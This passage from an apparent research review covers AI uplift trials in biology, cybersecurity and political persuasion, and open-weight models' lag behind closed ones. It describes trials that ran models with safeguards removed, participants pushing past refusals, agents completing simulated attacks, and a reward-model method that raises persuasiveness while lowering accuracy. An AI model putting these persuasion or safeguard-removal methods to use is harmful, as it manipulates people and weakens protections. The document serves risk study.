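These results make it harder to infer uplift from benchmark scores. A model's score can overstate what a novice will achieve with the model, as in molecular biology, or understate it, as on Humanity's Last Exam.

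### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A chat model cannot do the physical work of an experiment, so the person's laboratory skill limits the result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

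The trial randomly assigned 76 people to an internet-only group and 77 to a group that also had chat access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which filter prompts and answers, were off, but any refusals trained into the weights presumably remained. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the assignment. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

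The five tasks, which used non-pathogenic materials, were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The main outcome was whether participants completed the middle three, which together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models dividing the success rate by about four or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

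Results for individual tasks and steps were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The model group also reached each of the 22 monitored steps more often, except the final step of DNA assembly.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and a fourfold increase in the success rate on an average task looks very unlikely.

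Chat records and surveys help explain why the benefit was not larger. For DNA assembly, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner than the internet group, but their orders were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a procedure looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

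Participants' lack of skill at using AI may also have limited the benefit. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a lab problem. But people who used the models more did not do better in cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have raised the success rate.

### Why both results can be right

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the models multiplied the odds of accuracy by 4.16. If they had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by the same amount, from the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did. Low statistical power alone is therefore not a good explanation for the different results, and the trials probably measured different things.

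Think of success on a practical task as the product of two chances:

success = k × h

where k is the chance that someone works out what to do and h is the chance that they can then do it by hand. In a trial lasting an hour or two, a model can raise k several times over. Over eight weeks, an internet-only group can catch up by reading papers and watching videos. In an invented example, k ends up at 80% for the internet group and 95% for the model group, while h is 8% for both. The success rates are then 6.4% and 7.6%, or about five and six people in groups the size of Hong and colleagues'.

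The exception Zhang and colleagues reported supports this explanation, since the models' advantage disappeared when both groups had the right paper. The cell culture results in the laboratory trial also support it, since more than half of the internet group succeeded and the models' clearest benefit was speed. DNA assembly is different, because the models' answers were often wrong and k may not have risen much.

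Neither safeguards nor the age of the models can explain why the computer trial found more uplift than the laboratory trial. Safeguards were on in the computer trial, while the classifiers were off in the laboratory, and both trials used models from around mid-2025.

Two smaller laboratory trials are compatible with a modest effect but provide little evidence on their own. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon list both in their review of earlier trials. An Anthropic trial with eight participants found no evidence of uplift. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which had five people in each group, found a trend in favour of AI.

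### Planning trials in 2024 and 2025

In another kind of trial, people write plans for a weapon and experts grade them. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published an early trial of this kind, which used models from the summer of 2023. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chat model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64).

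In a 2024 trial, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students either internet access alone or internet access plus GPT-4. The trial also used a research variant of GPT-4. Model access improved results mildly at most, and the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Anthropic's 2024 trial is especially relevant to access styles because one group used Claude 3 with its normal training and another used a helpful-only version. The trial covered several types of weapon and found no significant uplift, but it had only 30 participants, all experts. If they were divided equally, each of the three groups had ten people. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in success from 20% to about 73%, so the trial can't show that safeguards made no difference.

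These three accounts come from Gupta and colleagues, who describe two of the trials inconsistently. In their table, they list the OpenAI trial as randomised and the Anthropic trial as controlled, but they write in the text that both companies' assessments lacked control groups. All three trials are mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

By 2025, Anthropic was finding larger effects. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the company's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the baseline because the internet was the most accessible alternative to AI. The model groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

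The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. The ratios alone do not show how good the plans were. They are also imprecise because each group had so few people, and chance could explain much of the difference between the two models.

Zhang and colleagues report that the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic called the stricter protections precautionary and provisional. Basing provisional protections partly on a small trial seems reasonable, because evidence too weak to establish the size of an effect may still justify a precaution that the company can later relax.

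### Amazon's trial: creating a plan and revising one

The trial by Gupta and colleagues was far larger, with 527 participants, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had chat access to an unreleased model under a false name. The paper does not state whether the model's safeguards were on.

In each domain, one group spent a day planning with the model, a second spent a day planning without it, and a third spent a day planning without it and then revised their plans with it on a second day. This design measures both *generative* uplift, the benefit of having the model when writing a plan from scratch, and *revisionist* uplift, the benefit of using it to improve an existing plan.

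Some of the estimated revisionist uplift could come from extra time and a second look rather than from the model. The group that returned had four more hours to work on its plans as well as access to the model, and no group revised its plans without the model. A fourth group revising with only a search engine would have separated these effects. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, because both groups wrote their plans in one day.

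Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, where they describe the main gain as technical help in creating plans. In chemistry, the model improved some non-scientific aspects of existing plans but not their technical quality. They found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domains, and biology caused the least concern. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results included significant changes in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one could have been misleading.

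The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, but higher ratings did not correspond to greater uplift. The experts judged the instruction at least expert-level for 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans, 68% of the radiological ones, 26% of the nuclear ones and 19% of the biological ones. Chemistry had the highest share but no confirmed uplift. Good instruction adds little if people can find equally good instruction online or cannot apply it.

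In response to the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. It reports that the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. This suggests that safeguards can reduce uplift for people using a hosted model, but Amazon did not publish the new scores.

### How well plan scores predict real success

Experts find it hard to judge how likely a written plan is to work. Amazon asked scientific experts and experts in terrorism and security to estimate the chance that each plan would succeed in delivering the weapon. For biological plans written with the model's help, the scientific experts gave an average of 7%, while the terrorism and security experts gave 25%. Both groups rated the same plans, though part of the gap may reflect their different knowledge.

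The laboratory trial offers a rare check on such judgments. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. Both groups overestimated the benefit of having a model most of all. Experts who grade weapons plans may make the same mistake, but researchers cannot check their grades with a comparable trial, because carrying out the plans would be unacceptable.

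Plan scores are still useful for comparing groups, because if graders are equally optimistic about every plan, their optimism largely cancels out of the difference. The comparison becomes less reliable if model-assisted plans are better written without being more workable. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were longer and contained more step-by-step lists, which could make a plan look more complete to a grader. Amazon's facilitators removed explicit references to the model from the plans, but differences in style are much harder to hide.

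### Trials in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, researchers can let participants attempt the whole task, because a simulated network can stand in for a real one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with more technical experience. Half had chat access to models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safeguards on, and the other half had no AI.

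Participants tried to complete three simulated attacks, each a chain of several steps. The estimated uplift was generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. If novices made up half of the sample, each group had about 40, and a trial of that size would fail to detect a rise from 20% to 38% more than half the time. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, so the results on those chains are weak evidence about uplift.

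The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The laboratory participants also got further through the early steps, but they did not finish more often. Counting only completed projects would have missed most of the models' apparent effect in both trials.

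Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up prompts. The refusals made participants less efficient, but the trial had no group with the safeguards off, so it can't show how many more attacks participants would have completed without the safeguards.

RAND's results were soon out of date. People with chatbots had struggled with the challenges in its trial for up to eight hours. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and work through a task. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

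The later test used newer models and let them act through tools instead of advising a person. Because both changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some novices the older models in an agent program and others the newer models in a chat window. The improvement didn't require fine-tuning or access to the weights. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. This is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves and did not test whether novices could.

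Other evidence suggests that agents may help experienced people more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams and found sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. However, Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use agents, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in many ways.

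Researchers are also studying how much models help defenders. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a trial in which each participant, a freelance software developer, repairs security flaws both with and without a model. The target is 60 participants. If models help defenders as much as attackers, the uplift measured in attack trials will overstate the increase in successful attacks.

### What kind of access the trials tested

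All eight of the larger or better-documented trials gave people some form of chat access. They differed mainly in whether the safeguards were on.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Safeguards on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning a biological attack | 15 teams | Not recorded in Gupta and colleagues' review |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biological threat creation | 100 people | GPT-4 and a research variant |
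| Anthropic, 2024 | Tasks on several types of weapon | 30 experts | On for one group, helpful-only for another |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Planning to acquire a biological weapon | 8 to 10 per group | Removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | 57 people | On |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory procedures | 153 people | Classifiers off |
| Gupta and colleagues | Planning with four types of weapon | 527 people | Not stated |
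| Aguirre and colleagues | Simulated cyberattacks | 157 people | On |

None of these trials is recorded as letting participants fine-tune a model or work with downloaded weights. The closest substitute is a trial of chat access with safeguards removed, such as Anthropic's in 2025. It approximates what a novice could do with an equally capable open-weight model after someone else had removed its refusals and given it a chat interface. It doesn't measure any gain the user might get from training the model further or connecting it to tools.

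Comparing the rows cannot fill the gap, because the trials also differ in their tasks and participants. Even the meaning of "novice" varies. Amazon required novices to have taken at least one relevant college course for every domain except nuclear, while Zhang and colleagues gave their short questions to people with degrees in subjects such as film and English literature.

Most of these trials recruited novices, and there is disagreement about whether they should. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with substantial expertise because such people could already plan an attack without a model, and because safety frameworks mostly cover whether a model gives new people that ability. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first, and that trials should study realistic attackers.

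Novices and specialists matter for different access decisions. For a chat product open to everyone, a central concern is how many novices could become capable of harm, and trials with novices address this directly. For fine-tuning or open weights, specialists matter out of proportion to their number because they are the most able to improve a model. The trials therefore provide the least evidence about the people who would gain most from the more permissive forms of access.

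## Persuasion trials that compare prompting with further training

Persuasion researchers have trained models further to change people's political opinions and compared them with prompted versions of the same models that lacked this training, testing both on thousands of participants. The biology and cybersecurity trials lack this comparison.

Persuasion suits this kind of study because the outcome is easy to measure. A participant states an opinion, talks to a model for a few minutes and states the opinion again, so no expert has to grade a plan. Online participants are also cheap enough for researchers to detect small differences between many versions of a model. If people's final opinions vary with a standard deviation of σ points, detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, with the same error rates as before, takes

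n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people per group. With an assumed σ of 20, that is about 1,570 people for a 2-point difference and 6,270 for a 1-point difference. The largest laboratory trial in biology had 153.

Unlike participants in a biology trial, who use the model, participants in a persuasion trial are its targets. The user is whoever runs the persuasion campaign, and in these studies the researchers did.

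### How the 2025 experiments worked

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political positions in areas such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The models ranged from a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

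Each participant rated a position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A model then argued for the position in a text conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards the participant answered the same three questions. The effect is

effect = mean final agreement after persuasion − mean final agreement in the control group

with an adjustment for initial opinions. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers assigned models, prompts and training methods at random, so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

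### Model size, prompts and personalisation

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open-weight models the same general chat training. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points among these models and 1.59 points across all models. Among models that their developers had prepared for release, the estimate was 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

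Developers' own training may explain why size mattered less in that last group. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok-3 (9.05), which are both thought to be much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.50 points in a direct comparison. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI trained the later one, though outsiders don't know what the company changed.

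The researchers also tried eight prompts. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points, while a prompt that emphasised facts and evidence produced 10.60. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, two techniques from the persuasion literature, both did worse than the basic prompt.

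Personalisation added little. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

### Two kinds of further training

The second experiment tested two training methods on Meta's Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions.

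The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.26 points (p = 0.230). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.7, so this training almost certainly had no large benefit. The model may have learned little from these examples. Some participants may have changed their opinions a lot because they were easy to persuade, and imitating the model's side of those conversations would not help it persuade other people.

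The second method used a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model wrote k candidate replies, r₁ to rₖ, and the system sent the one with the highest score:

chosen reply = the rᵢ with the largest R(h, rᵢ)

where h is the conversation so far and R is the reward model's score. With 12 candidates per turn, this added 2.32 points for the two Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues give their effect without it as 7.3 points.

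The reward model leaves the persuading model's weights unchanged, so the method resembles repeated attempts with a trained judge. If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the scores have a correlation of ρ with it, the gain per reply is about

gain ≈ ρ × s × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 candidates to 20 therefore adds only about 15% to the gain, and a model whose replies are all much alike gains little from any number. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the reward model added only 0.63 points, on average, to the closed models.

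The reward model raised persuasiveness by an average of 2.32 points for the Llama models, almost the same as the 2.29 points gained from the best prompt. The paper's abstract reports relative increases of up to 51% from further training and up to 27% from prompting, which makes training look almost twice as powerful. The 51% appears to come from the smaller Llama model, which started from a low base.

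### A small open model against GPT-4o

Using a reward model to select its replies raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could train and run highly persuasive systems without a closed model's safeguards.

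Running the small Llama model takes little computing power, but the method has other requirements. The researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations with recorded changes of opinion, and they trained the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The system that matched GPT-4o therefore contained a hosted copy of GPT-4o. An open-weight reward model might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test one. The small Llama also matched only an older closed model, not the best one in the study.

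### Newer models with only a prompt

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. They used six closed models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political opinions, every model received the facts-and-evidence prompt from the earlier study. The researchers report no extra training for persuasion.

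The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. The table gives effects on political opinions, in points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

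These leads come closer to measuring uplift than the 2025 effects do, because a campaign without AI would use human persuaders. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was prompted to explain what donations achieve, and others talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

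Much of the models' advantage came from writing more and faster. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and they did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

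Prompting was therefore enough to beat expert humans. The study included no persuasion-trained model, so it does not show how much training would have added. Comparing its effects with those from 2025 would not show this either, because the models, issues and control conversations all differ.

### More claims, more errors

Both studies connect persuasion to the number of checkable claims a model makes. In the 2025 experiments, prompts that produced one more claim per conversation moved opinions by another 0.30 points on average. The most persuasive prompt also made some models less accurate. With the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that prompt, compared with 78% under the others. An AI system with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

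The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4.89 percentage points but did not make the models reliably more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

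False claims do not seem to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. In 2026, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at spotting errors, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied.

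The number of claims probably explains only part of what training added. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' count. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Either those extra claims were unusually effective, or the reward model was also selecting for something else.

Using facts also made chatbots more persuasive in election experiments. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on a related study in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Chatbots that the researchers told not to use facts were much less persuasive.

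### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first 2025 experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their opinion experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

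Nobody has run the same long follow-up on the persuasion-trained models of 2025, so it is unknown whether the gain from training fades faster or more slowly than the gain from prompting.

The trials also paid people to have long conversations that most would not seek out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder. That seems likely, because much of the effect depended on long exchanges full of facts. But a lack of visible campaigns is weak evidence about how much a conversation would persuade someone who had one.

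### What kind of access each gain required

The 2025 experiments give unusually good evidence about cause and effect because random assignment rules out the possibility that more persuadable people happened to get the trained models. The reward model caused the Llama models' gain. Supervised fine-tuning, the only method that changed a model's weights to make it more persuasive, had no clear effect. The table lists the least access a campaign would need to obtain each gain.

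| Change | Average gain in points | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 | Chat |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | Chat, for the version that uses only a prompt |
| Reward model, with Llama | 2.32 | Sampling API, plus fine-tuning of a second model to score replies |
| Reward model, with closed models | 0.63 | The same |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with Llama | 0.26, not significant | Secure fine-tuning or open weights |
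| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | 3.50 | Chat, once the developer has released it |

A campaigner with only a chat window could copy the model's replies to each person by hand, but an API lets a program run thousands of conversations at once. API access therefore affects how many people a campaign reaches more than how persuasive each conversation is. None of the gains in the table strictly required open weights. The researchers used the reward model with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose weights they did not have.

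Open weights could still add uplift that these trials did not measure. The researchers did not try using the reward model's scores in reinforcement fine-tuning, which could have trained the persuading model to write better replies. They also expected the reward model to work better when choosing between replies written under different prompts. Neither study compared a model with its safeguards on and off. The closed models evidently argued for ordinary policy positions when told to, but a provider might block a campaign of deception that a downloaded model would carry out.

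A lack of suitable data may limit training for persuasion more than a lack of access to weights. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, partly because transcripts labelled with changes of opinion could help others train persuasive models. An ordinary campaigner with a fine-tuning account might not have such transcripts.

A trial comparing kinds of access would have to let campaigners, rather than researchers, set up the AI systems. It would randomly assign the campaigners to different kinds of access and measure the opinions of the people their systems talk to. It would need many campaigners, no matter how many conversations each one ran.

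## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and who uses them for what

The most capable models are closed, so most people who choose between a hosted service and downloaded weights are also choosing between different models. Evaluators express the difference in capability as a lag, the number of months since closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and eight months.

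### How to measure a lag

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on date D with a score of S. If T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored S or more, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had a score of 60, so a short lag still left GLM-5.2 nine points behind.

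Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its own index of general capability. Its October 2025 figures were three months and 7 points.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't quite match. If the closed frontier rises by 14 points a year, roughly its recent pace, a four-month lag corresponds to about 5 points. The mismatch arises partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.60. The first closed model to reach that level appears to be Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, which makes the lag five months. During those months, GPT-5.4 Pro raised the closed frontier by 4.28 points, but Kimi K2.6 trailed it by 6.13 because Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45, already 1.85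 points above Kimi K2.6.

These estimates are also imprecise. At 14 points a year, an error of one point moves the lag by almost a month. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the lag would be more than eight months at the bottom of that interval and zero at the top. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the intervals for other models are skewed in the same direction and some of the error should cancel. Even so, a difference of a month or two between estimates may mean very little.

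### The lag in cybersecurity

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of leading open-weight models on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. A limit of 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks did not change which closed models the two matched.

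The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was probably longer than AISI's headline range. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer long simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

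AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It does not assume that the lag will keep shrinking, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026 that open-weight models had not yet matched. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the 4-to-7-month figure is not an estimate for biology or persuasion.

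If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of L months means closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long as open-weight models can. That factor is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. When closed models can handle tasks that take a person ten hours, open-weight models would handle tasks of about 3.6 to 5.6 hours. These task lengths are calculated from an assumed steady trend, not measured directly.

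### American evaluations and newer models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro: about eight months across cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a statistical method from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

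CAISI then rescaled ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, and about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6. The cyber result agrees with AISI's result on short tasks.

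Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert these differences into a lag in months.

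Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that it matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. A single benchmark can show a shorter lag. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, while Mythos Preview, which is only four to five months older, did so in 56 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

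| Source | Open-weight model | Area | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 (from release dates) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 (from release dates) |
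| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long cyber attacks | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than elsewhere, but CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, so the table does not support a general rule. The lag can also be longer in other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

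Open-weight models may not trail closed ones at all on some tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which the security company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications, which no model could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and the other closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, found fewer. However, each model received the same 100 leads and ran inside A Security's own four-agent system, so the test did not measure how well a model could find its way into an unfamiliar network.

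### What distorts a lag

Training aimed at a benchmark can make the lag look too short. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with closed models about two months old, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included a private software test, PortBench, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but both models scored above 90%, which left little room for a difference. DeepSeek may therefore have trained for the public tests, or it may have reported only those that suited its model.

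The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared private and public benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect, but its finding fits CAISI's.

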